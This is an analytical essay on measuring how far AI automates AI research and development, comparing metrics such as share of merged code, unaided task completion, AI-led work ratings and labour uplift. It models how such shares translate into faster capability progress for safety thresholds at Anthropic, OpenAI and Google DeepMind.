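The software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, is the fastest. Its main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new frontier model, though fine-tuning an existing one takes much less time.

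In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work for better chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but the first few chips add little to the total. Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, based on how quickly Nvidia's AI chip sales have been doubling.

The chip production loop is the slowest. In this loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, construct the factories and make more chips. A new factory takes years to build.

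Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first. AI companies can observe their own work and generate the data needed to automate it. Chip engineers mostly work elsewhere, pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas on physical hardware. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

A threshold on "AI research" at an AI company could easily miss the two slower loops. Much of the work on chip technology happens at Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. A safety framework at OpenAI or Anthropic does not bind any of these companies. Google is a partial exception because it designs its own chips, but a threshold based on whether AI can replace AI researchers would still leave out its chip engineers. AI tools also move between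 companies. Substrate, a semiconductor company, has used Google's AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Google can see that Substrate uses the tool, but any effect on AI would come later, through chips that Substrate or its customers make.

The omission could matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop, once fully automated by AI, could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Adding chip technology raises this to about 75%, and adding chip production as well raises it to about 90%. These are rough judgements that set aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Taken at face value, they imply about a 40% chance that progress would accelerate only with help from the hardware loops.

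On the other hand, the slower loops leave more time to respond and are harder to hide. Chip factories are enormous, and chipmakers publish their sales. The software loop needs an alarm most urgently because it is the fastest and easiest to hide.

### Many small gains

A hypothetical company measures how much useful training it gets per dollar spent on computing. AI improves this figure in five areas, by between 1% and 5% a quarter. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the gains from chips arrive evenly instead of with each new generation.

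| Area | Gain each quarter | Total after two years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scheduling of machines | 1% | 1.08 times |
| Chip design | 2% | 1.17 times |
| Kernels | 3% | 1.27 times |
| Training code | 4% | 1.37 times |
| Data | 5% | 1.48 times |
| All five combined | 15.9% | 3.25 times |

Gains of this kind multiply, so after eight quarters the company gets more than three times as much training for its money, although none of the five areas has improved by half. The largest of its forty separate improvements was 5%, so a rule that made staff report any improvement above 10% would have caught none of them.

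The NanoGPT speedrun is a real example of the same arithmetic. In 22 months, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up that works out to about 4.6% per record if spread evenly over the 77 records. METR rated each idea for originality and found that the two lowest categories, which included switching to a newer software library and adjusting settings, together accounted for a speed-up of about 21 times. People made most of these improvements, and some would not carry over to larger models, but at least one, the Muon optimizer, did. This method for adjusting a network during training came out of the speedrun and was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

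The invented example assumes the gains are independent. But two teams may speed up the same bottleneck, or a new model design may make last year's kernel useless. If such overlaps halved every gain, the total after two years would be about 1.8 times instead of 3.25.

Even a large total does not prove that AI has accelerated progress, because efficiency was already improving. METR cites two analyses estimating that the computation needed to train a model like GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. The company in the example improves by a factor of 1.8 a year. If AI is making improvements that people would otherwise have made, the pace has barely changed. If AI's gains come on top of those improvements, efficiency grows about threefold a year and doubles roughly twice as often as before. The list of forty improvements would look the same in both cases, and the company could distinguish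 them only with a baseline from before AI took over the work.

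## What share of the work AI does

After a company has decided which work counts as AI development, it must still choose a unit for measuring that work, and at least five are plausible. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its new code and led about 26% of its AI research and development. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of one class of research tasks unaided. Each figure is a fraction of something different, so the figures do not contradict each other.

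| Unit | AI's part | The whole |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Lines that AI wrote | All lines added to the company's shared codebase |
| Tasks completed unaided | Tasks that agents finished with no human intervention | All tasks that people gave to agents |
| Projects AI leads | Projects in which AI does most of the work from a general request | All projects |
| Human hours replaced | Hours people would have spent on work that AI now does | All the hours the work would take without AI |
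| Decisions | Decisions that AI makes | All decisions made during the research |

### Merged code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared codebase its systems run on, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

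Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is more cautious because the attribution misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other software generated.

Most of the code Claude writes at Anthropic adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, or 800 lines for every 100 before. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 160 were not Claude's, and some of them were automatically generated. If Claude wrote 90%, only 80 lines remain. People may therefore be writing somewhat more code than before or somewhat less, so an 80% share does not mean that they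 write a fifth of what they used to. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

AI's share of merged code also rises if AI writes longer code. An agent that takes 300 lines to do what an engineer would do in 100 is credited with three times as much code for the same work. The share also rises when AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so a person probably wouldn't have done it.

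Part of the rise since early 2025 in the recorded share of code written by AI could also come from agents editing files directly. Engineers used to copy Claude's suggestions out of a chat window, and a pasted line may well look like the engineer's own in the company's records.

Measuring AI's share of the work by merged code leaves out everything that isn't code, including choosing experiments and interpreting their results. It also counts every line equally, so a one-line change to how a model learns counts for less than a page of routine tests.

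### Tasks completed unaided

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

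OpenAI had described its general method in September. An AI classifier judges how each task turned out, and the company groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which is sensible but tilts the results away from the large part of research that is not easy to check.

The 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and those tasks might make up a tenth of OpenAI's research or nine tenths. Even if the agents stayed the same, the rate would rise if researchers learned to stop making hopeless requests and fall if they became more ambitious. OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this change, so the agents may have improved by more than the doubling suggests.

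The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks, because agents do much better at some kinds than others. Suppose a company's agents attempted only two kinds of task and matched OpenAI's success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run finished models. With equal numbers of each, the company would report an average of 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the average would rise to about 66%, even if the agents hadn't improved at either kind.

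The unaided rate also leaves out much useful partial work by AI, because a task counts as aided whether the person typed one short correction or had to fix the whole task. The rate can also rise because researchers stop stepping in on tasks that would have succeeded without their help.

Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The gap between this figure and OpenAI's 46% five months later doesn't show that Anthropic's agents were better, because the two companies measured different things. Anthropic sorted its sessions by how open-ended the problem was, while OpenAI sorted its tasks by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended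 problem can be quick to solve.

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is even harder to assess. When OpenAI announced the intern on September 6, it said the system could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the company's agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction and does not specify how often the system must succeed. For the same reason, it is hard to infer from the announcement how much of OpenAI's research the intern does.

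### Epoch AI's task list

To say what fraction of its research AI leads, a company first needs a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI began describing this work two years before it published its task list. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports conversations with eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. They described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and studying the results. Planning was vital but seemed to take little of their time. Coding and debugging took much more, even for senior researchers who managed teams.

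All eight expected automation over the next five years to come mainly through engineering, but they disagreed about how much. One called a 20% to 50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two thought that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-English descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. These two were closest to being right. By May 2026 an Anthropic employee was describing a job in which people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them.

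For most occupations, economists study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI found it far too coarse for AI research. The closest job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI's own list, published in June 2026, is much more detailed. It divides "running", one of its six phases, into watching training runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping finished models available to users. Each of these contains several tasks. Epoch AI split a task if it had parts that AI would plausibly automate at very different times.

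Anthropic later applied Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to its own work. The table combines Epoch AI's definitions with the results Anthropic reported for August 2026.

| Rating | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Under 10% for ratings 0 to 2 together |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
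| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | Roughly two thirds |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves | About 26% |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

### How Anthropic judged that AI "led"

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating.

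Anthropic reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, so the share grew at least 26-fold in six months. Part of that growth comes from the cut-off. Only a rating of 4 or more counts as leading, so a task adds nothing to the share as it rises from 0 to 3, then adds its full weight when it reaches 4. If most tasks were already close to the cut-off in February, a modest improvement in the models would have carried many of them across it. The same could happen again, because about two thirds of the work is now rated 3. If all of that moved up one level, Claude would lead more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development.

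A jump like that has the advantage of being noticeable. But a company that wanted to know how far its research had changed would learn more from all six ratings than from the share above one cutoff.

The difference between a 3 and a 4 also depends partly on how people behave. A busy researcher who stops directing the work closely and starts approving it after a quick look could move a task from 3 to 4 without any improvement in the model. Using Claude to rate Claude adds another uncertainty, since two copies of a model may share blind spots. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor such metrics, with access to internal data.

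Anthropic's figure covers kinds of work. Applying the idea to whole projects is harder because a project contains many tasks, and people can disagree about which of them amounts to leading it. In the AI safety project where Claude's agents far outperformed two human researchers, the agents designed every experiment, working for 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. By Epoch AI's definition the agents probably led the project, but a research manager might say that whoever picked the problem did. Counting projects also doesn't measure the quality of their results, and the method from this project did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

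### How much each task should count

Any share based on a task list depends on how much weight each task gets. The simplest method is to weight all tasks equally, but then the share depends on how finely the list is divided. Splitting "debugging" into five tasks, for example, makes it count five times instead of once. Epoch AI deliberately divided tasks that need research taste more finely, because people disagree most about those. Equal weights would therefore make taste count for more on its list than on a coarser one, which may be good but would be a side effect of how the list was divided.

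Weighting by working hours seems fairer but has the opposite bias. Owen's researchers spent relatively little time on planning, so planning would hardly count, even though a badly chosen project can waste months of engineering.

The hours researchers spend on each task also change as AI takes over. Suppose a researcher used to spend 80 hours a month on coding and 20 on planning, and AI now does nearly all the coding, leaving the researcher 5 hours of it. The task AI has taken over makes up 80% of the job if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but 20% (5 hours out of 25) if they are weighted by the current ones. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem when households change what they buy, and they usually handle it by fixing a basket of goods and updating it periodically. A company could do the same with research tasks, provided it published the basket.

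For safety purposes, the ideal measure would weight each task by how much it matters to the feedback loop, but nobody knows those weights. Epoch AI says that turning its ratings into a forecast would require knowing which tasks AI has to automate to start an intelligence explosion, and that these may not include some of today's tasks. For example, people write memos to summarise what they have learned, but AI systems may have other ways to share it.

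### Hours and decisions

Counting the human hours that AI replaces gets closer to what many people mean by "share of the work". But nobody observes the hours people would have worked without AI, so someone has to estimate them. Owen asked the researchers to imagine an AI that could complete a test that involved replacing a component of a language model with a more efficient version and measuring the result. One said that such an AI would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. Both could be right about their own jobs, so an estimate for a whole company depends heavily on which researchers are asked.

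The estimate rises without any real change if it includes work that people would never have done, such as the four years of bug fixes at Anthropic. It also gives equal weight to an hour of choosing a research direction and an hour of tidying up code, as the other units do.

Companies can measure how long their agents run, but this doesn't show how much of the work the agents do. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 76% of all hours worked. But an agent that takes twice as long over the same job adds twice as many hours, and if five agents attempt the same problem, all their hours count even if researchers throw away four of the answers. Spending similarly shows how heavily researchers rely on agents, but not how much the agents contribute. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than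 $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and Udinmwen reported in November that some were using up to $23,000.

Decisions may matter most, since whoever makes them determines where the research goes, but they are also the hardest to count. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 as part of its safety monitoring. Most were presumably tiny, such as whether to open a file, but if every decision counted equally, AI's share would be close to 100%. OpenAI says people still make its biggest decisions, such as what to research and whether to release a model, so AI's share of those would be close to zero. A company can get almost any figure in between by changing how important a decision must be to count, and it can raise the figure by having agents work in smaller steps.

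An experiment at Anthropic suggests how the share might grow for medium-sized decisions. The company found 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 won 64%.

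These were moments when people had chosen badly, so beating them was easier than usual. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage because it suggests that researchers will have reason to leave more of these choices to AI, though it does not show how many they already leave to it.

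### One month in an invented laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory has 50 researchers and 20 projects. In one month it merges a million lines of code, and AI wrote 900,000 of them. The researchers give AI agents 2,000 tasks, and the agents complete 900 of them without help. AI leads three of the projects, and people lead the other 17 while using AI for much of the coding.

| Unit | AI's part | The whole | Share |
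|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merged code | 900,000 lines | 1,000,000 lines | 90% |
| Tasks completed unaided | 900 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 45% |
| Projects AI leads | 3 projects | 20 projects | 15% |

The laboratory could truthfully publish any of these figures. Suppose it had also promised to tighten security once AI did half of its research. It would be past that threshold if it counted code, close to it if it counted tasks, and far from it if it counted projects. Unless the promise specified which to count, the managers could choose after seeing the results.

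The next month, the laboratory has the same models and staff, and its research goes as well as before. But agents reformat some old files, which adds another million lines of AI-written code to the count. Researchers start splitting each job that agents can handle into two. A manager lists each AI-led project as three. AI's share of merged code is now 95%, its share of tasks completed unaided is 62%, and its share of projects is 35%.

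Figures for AI's share of the work can mislead without anyone being dishonest, because people split jobs to suit the tools they have and companies reorganise their projects all the time. A company can guard against this by keeping its definitions fixed and, if they do change, recalculating the old figures, as long as it has kept the records.

### Why the share may never reach 100%

AI changes what research work there is to do, but all these measures treat that work as a fixed quantity that AI gradually takes over. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure.

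Some of the new work falls to people. At Anthropic, agents write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, so Claude now reads every proposed change before engineers merge it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website, which leaves the rest for someone or something else to catch. Employees working with AI also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

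In the invented laboratory, 50 researchers work a total of 8,000 hours a month. Suppose AI learns to do everything they used to do, but every ten hours' worth of AI work needs one hour of human direction and checking. AI then does 8,000 hours' worth of work a month and people do 800 hours, so AI's share is 8,000 out of 8,800, or 91%.

The researchers now have 7,200 hours to spare. If they use all of them to direct and check more AI work, AI does 80,000 hours' worth and people do 8,000. The laboratory gets through ten times as much work as it did before AI, yet AI's share is still 91%. In general,

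AI's share = 1 ÷ (1 + c)

where c is the number of human hours needed for each hour's worth of AI work. The total amount of work does not appear in the formula, so the share can stay the same while the amount of research grows enormously.

The share rises only when c falls. If researchers spend a tenth as long on each piece of work, c drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and AI's share rises to 99%. They could be spending less time because AI has become reliable enough to need less checking, or because they have become careless. The share is the same in both cases, but only carelessness widens the oversight gap.

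AI's share of the work reaches 100% only when nobody directs or checks any of it. At 99%, a laboratory's researchers could be overseeing a hundred times as much work as they once did themselves, spending 36 seconds on each hour's worth. The laboratory would still not meet a threshold that required full automation.

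## Why a large share can mean a small change in pace

AI can take over most of the work at a company while the company's models improve only slightly faster than before, because labour uplift can be much larger than acceleration. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish, and part of the gain in each new model comes from a larger training run rather than from the researchers' ideas.

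In early 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%. The median was 100%, which means working twice as fast. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. These estimates are compatible, because a labour uplift of 2 works out to an acceleration of about 1.2.

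### What an uplift figure measures

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The same week's work now takes 22 hours, an uplift of 40 ÷ 22, or about 1.8.

The researcher probably still works 40 hours, though. If half of those hours still go to coding, they produce as much code as 200 hours did before. The week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI, an uplift of 5.5. But the researcher was already writing the most useful code before AI, so the extra code is less useful per line.

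METR (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new ones, which in this example means between 1.8 and 5.5. People who are asked how long this week's work would have taken without AI will give answers near the top of that range.

The change in pace also depends on whether AI acts like faster researchers or like more of them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calls these serial and parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 10 is as useful as having every researcher do everything ten times faster. A parallel uplift of 10 is as useful as having ten times as many researchers, which is worth less because large teams have to coordinate and some jobs can't be split.

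A serial uplift of even 4 would be remarkable. Anthropic reported roughly that figure for its Mythos Preview model in April. Under the straightforward interpretation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI help but did four hours' work in every hour. If this were true, it would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner, according to the article.

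### From share to pace in three steps

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the rest allows. The same rule applies to research. Let f be the fraction of researchers' time, before AI, that went on tasks AI now speeds up, and let s be how many times faster those tasks go. Then

labour uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, a job that took 100 hours now takes 28. The part AI doesn't help with still takes 20 hours, and the rest takes 8. The uplift is 100 ÷ 28, or about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 5, because the 20 hours would remain.

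The next step brings in compute, since researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them. Economists often describe production that needs several inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each power is one half:

speed of software progress = √(labour uplift) × √(experiment compute)

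Experiment compute here is measured relative to what the company would have had anyway. If AI doesn't change that amount, the term is 1, and software progress speeds up by the square root of the uplift. An uplift of 3.6 makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast.

Software is in turn only one part of capability growth. Suppose training compute and software efficiency each double once a year, so that effective compute goes through two doublings. If software progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, efficiency doubles 1.9 times a year while training compute still doubles once. That makes 2.9 doublings instead of 2, so capabilities improve about 1.4 times as fast. In general, if software accounts for half of capability growth,

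overall pace = ½ + ½ × speed of software progress

The table shows the results of these steps for different shares of the work. The last column shows the results for AI that does its tasks a hundred times faster.

| Share of work AI speeds up (f) | Labour uplift, s = 10 | Software progress, s = 10 | Overall pace, s = 10 | Overall pace, s = 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
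| 80% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If AI works ten times faster, an alarm set at double the usual pace won't go off until AI has sped up about 99% of the work. That share falls to about 90% if AI works a hundred times faster, and even faster AI would barely lower it further. This is because doubling the pace requires software progress to triple, which requires an uplift of 9, so the work that AI doesn't speed up can make up at most a ninth of the original total.

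The last column also shows that such an alarm might give little warning. The first 90% of automation doubles the pace, and the next nine percentage points double it again. A company that needs a year to prepare for fast progress would do better to watch the work that AI still can't do.

The f in these formulas is also smaller than the figures companies tend to publish. Suppose researchers at a company used to spend half their time coding, and AI now does 80% of that coding ten times faster. The company can say that AI writes 80% of its code, but f is only 40%. The uplift is about 1.6, software progress is 1.25 times as fast, and capabilities improve about 1.1 times as fast.

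### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that extra code is useless without extra planning. In practice, researchers can to some extent substitute plentiful AI coding for scarce judgement. For example, they can have AI build and test all ten candidate designs instead of thinking hard about which one is best.

Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. At σ = 1 the tasks combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, and above 1 they replace each other easily. The general formula, which Kwa applies to coding, is

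labour uplift = (f × s^(σ−1) + (1 − f))^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because it divides by zero, but the uplift approaches s^f as σ approaches 1. The next table gives the share of work AI must speed up to double the overall pace, with the other two steps unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
|---:|---:|---:|
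| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 74% |
| 1 | 95% | 48% |
| 2 | 89% | 8% |

If AI is ten times faster, substitution changes little, because doubling the pace needs an uplift of 9 and AI could provide at most 10. If AI is a hundred times faster, substitution makes a large difference. At σ = 1, the pace doubles when AI has sped up about half of the work. The 8% in the bottom row would require researchers to spend about 90% of their time on work that used to take 8% of it, which is hard to imagine in a real laboratory.

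Anthropic's records suggest that research doesn't need code and other work in fixed proportions. Kwa assumes that researchers there used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median answer among people he asked. With fixed proportions, code output could at most double, even if coding took no time, because researchers would have only twice as many hours for everything else. Code output per contributor actually rose eightfold. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times faster and that staff now spent less than 17% of their time on it.

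That conclusion assumes the new code is as useful as the old. If it is, Amdahl's law overstates how long a threshold based on pace would go uncrossed. At σ between 0.5 and 1, very fast AI could double the pace while a quarter to a half of the old work remains untouched by AI.

### Weights, compute and the work that remains

The weights in the other two steps are assumptions too. If software accounted for all capability growth instead of half, software progress would only have to double, which would take an uplift of 4. If labour's power in the Cobb-Douglas function were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the uplift needed for a doubled pace would fall from 9 to about 5. At 0.3 it would rise to about 39, and a company could automate almost everything without doubling its pace.

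The table also assumes that AI has no effect on how much useful experimenting a company can do. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so automated researchers might ease their own bottleneck. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and also halves the compute each experiment needs. That has the same effect as doubling experiment compute, so the overall pace rises to about 1.8 instead of 1.4. But if AI researchers take chips away from experiments, the pace will be lower than the table suggests.

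Some evidence suggests that AI still has trouble with work that matters a great deal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The published technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing to run experiments.

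One technique is a small sample, and a company might make up for weak invention with a huge number of modest improvements. But if inventing techniques took 10% of researchers' time and nothing could replace that work, labour uplift could never exceed a factor of 10, however quickly AI did the rest.

### What eightfold code output implies

Kwa estimated the labour uplift at Anthropic from its eightfold rise in code, assuming that AI helped only with coding. At σ = 1, researchers keep spending half their time on code, and the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

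The answer barely changes for other values of σ:

| σ | Speed-up of coding that this implies | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved some of their time out of coding. To produce eight times as much code in fewer hours, they must be coding much more than eight times faster, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, some of the extra code comes from longer hours of coding, so the speed-up is smaller, but the extra code is worth more. METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that these effects nearly cancel. They would cancel almost exactly if output had risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. The same method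 would give a much less certain answer for a company whose code output had risen thirtyfold.

A bigger uncertainty is the value of the extra code. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, changes made with AI were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long as those made without it. Applying a middle value of 1.83 to Anthropic leaves a real increase of about 4.4 times and an uplift of around 2.

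Staff may also write code they enjoy but hardly need. At METR, people have used AI to build a tool that draws a project's task dependencies, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. His colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Rush says, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. On Kwa's simplest formula, the uplift would then be about 1.6. In 2025, Redwood Research similarly guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

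An uplift of 2.83 makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, according to a formula Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The formula raises labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thought Anthropic might reach within the next year or so.

Greenblatt's formula, unlike the three-step calculation, has no separate step for the growth of training compute. Under the three-step calculation, an uplift of 2.83 makes capabilities improve 1.3 times as fast. An uplift of 3.5, which doubles the pace of research in Greenblatt's formula, makes them improve about 1.4 times as fast. Anyone who defines a threshold as a doubling therefore has to specify whether research or capabilities must go twice as fast.

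It also has to specify what caused the doubling. Kwa describes a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while its labour uplift reaches 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would be about five times as fast, but AI labour would account for only a factor of two. A rule that counts only AI's contribution would only just be met. Some of the extra compute would be needed to maintain the old pace, because new ideas get harder to find, but such a rule could still miss a large change.

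### Working backwards from a doubled pace

The same arithmetic can estimate how fast researchers are working from how fast capabilities are improving. Cotra (2026) did this in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, after her colleagues at METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra thinks this doubling crossed the company's own threshold, but she found its implications for labour more striking.

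Training compute contributes to capabilities without any help from AI researchers, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two to make capabilities improve twice as fast. Cotra estimates that it became 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up, and AI's part in it, are uncertain. She then squares these figures, on the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and gets a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 9.

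Diminishing returns push the estimate higher. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. In the past, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more compute. To sustain a faster pace without buying compute more quickly, a company needs its labour to grow more quickly. If AI made researchers nine times faster and then stopped improving, progress would double at first and then drift back towards its old rate. Cotra therefore thinks the uplift after several months of faster progress may have to be about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

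She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic probably could not have reached the same speed by hiring any number of people. In informal reports, Anthropic staff estimated their uplift from internal models at a factor of about 12, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But people judge their own speed poorly. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

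An uplift of 10 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own ratings for August, in which Claude led or did large parts of about 92% of the work. Even if AI sped up all of that work, under Amdahl's law those tasks would have to go about 46 times faster on average, yet people were still closely directing most of them. At σ = 1, the tasks would have to go about 12 times faster, which is more plausible but still a large speedup.

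Cotra's estimate of 10 in November is also four times Kwa's 2.5 in July. Part of the gap exists because Kwa deliberately counted only help with coding and used data from the spring, while Cotra's figure includes every kind of help and several months of newer models. But a fourfold rise between spring and autumn would be extraordinarily fast. One of the estimates may be wrong, or some of Anthropic's faster progress may have come from something other than AI labour, such as extra compute. Cotra's method squares the change in pace to estimate the change in labour, so small errors about pace become large errors about labour.

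### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's statement

At Google DeepMind, for example, AI writes most of the code, but the pace of research has not clearly changed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

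This is roughly what the three-step calculation predicts. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI now does 60% of it ten times faster. The labour uplift is about 1.4, and capabilities improve about 8% faster. A change that small would be very hard to see in an index that moves a little with every new model. The steady index is therefore good evidence against a doubling in pace but weak evidence against a modest speed-up.

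Within seven weeks of that report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported on November 29 that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps people build its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging among the AI's tasks, and notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

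Both statements could be true. If AI's help made capabilities improve 1.2 times as fast, it would account for a sixth of current progress, and at 1.4 times as fast, more than a quarter. An executive could fairly call either share a major factor, while a safety team looking for a doubling could call the speedup insignificant. The company's tools may also have improved between October and late November.

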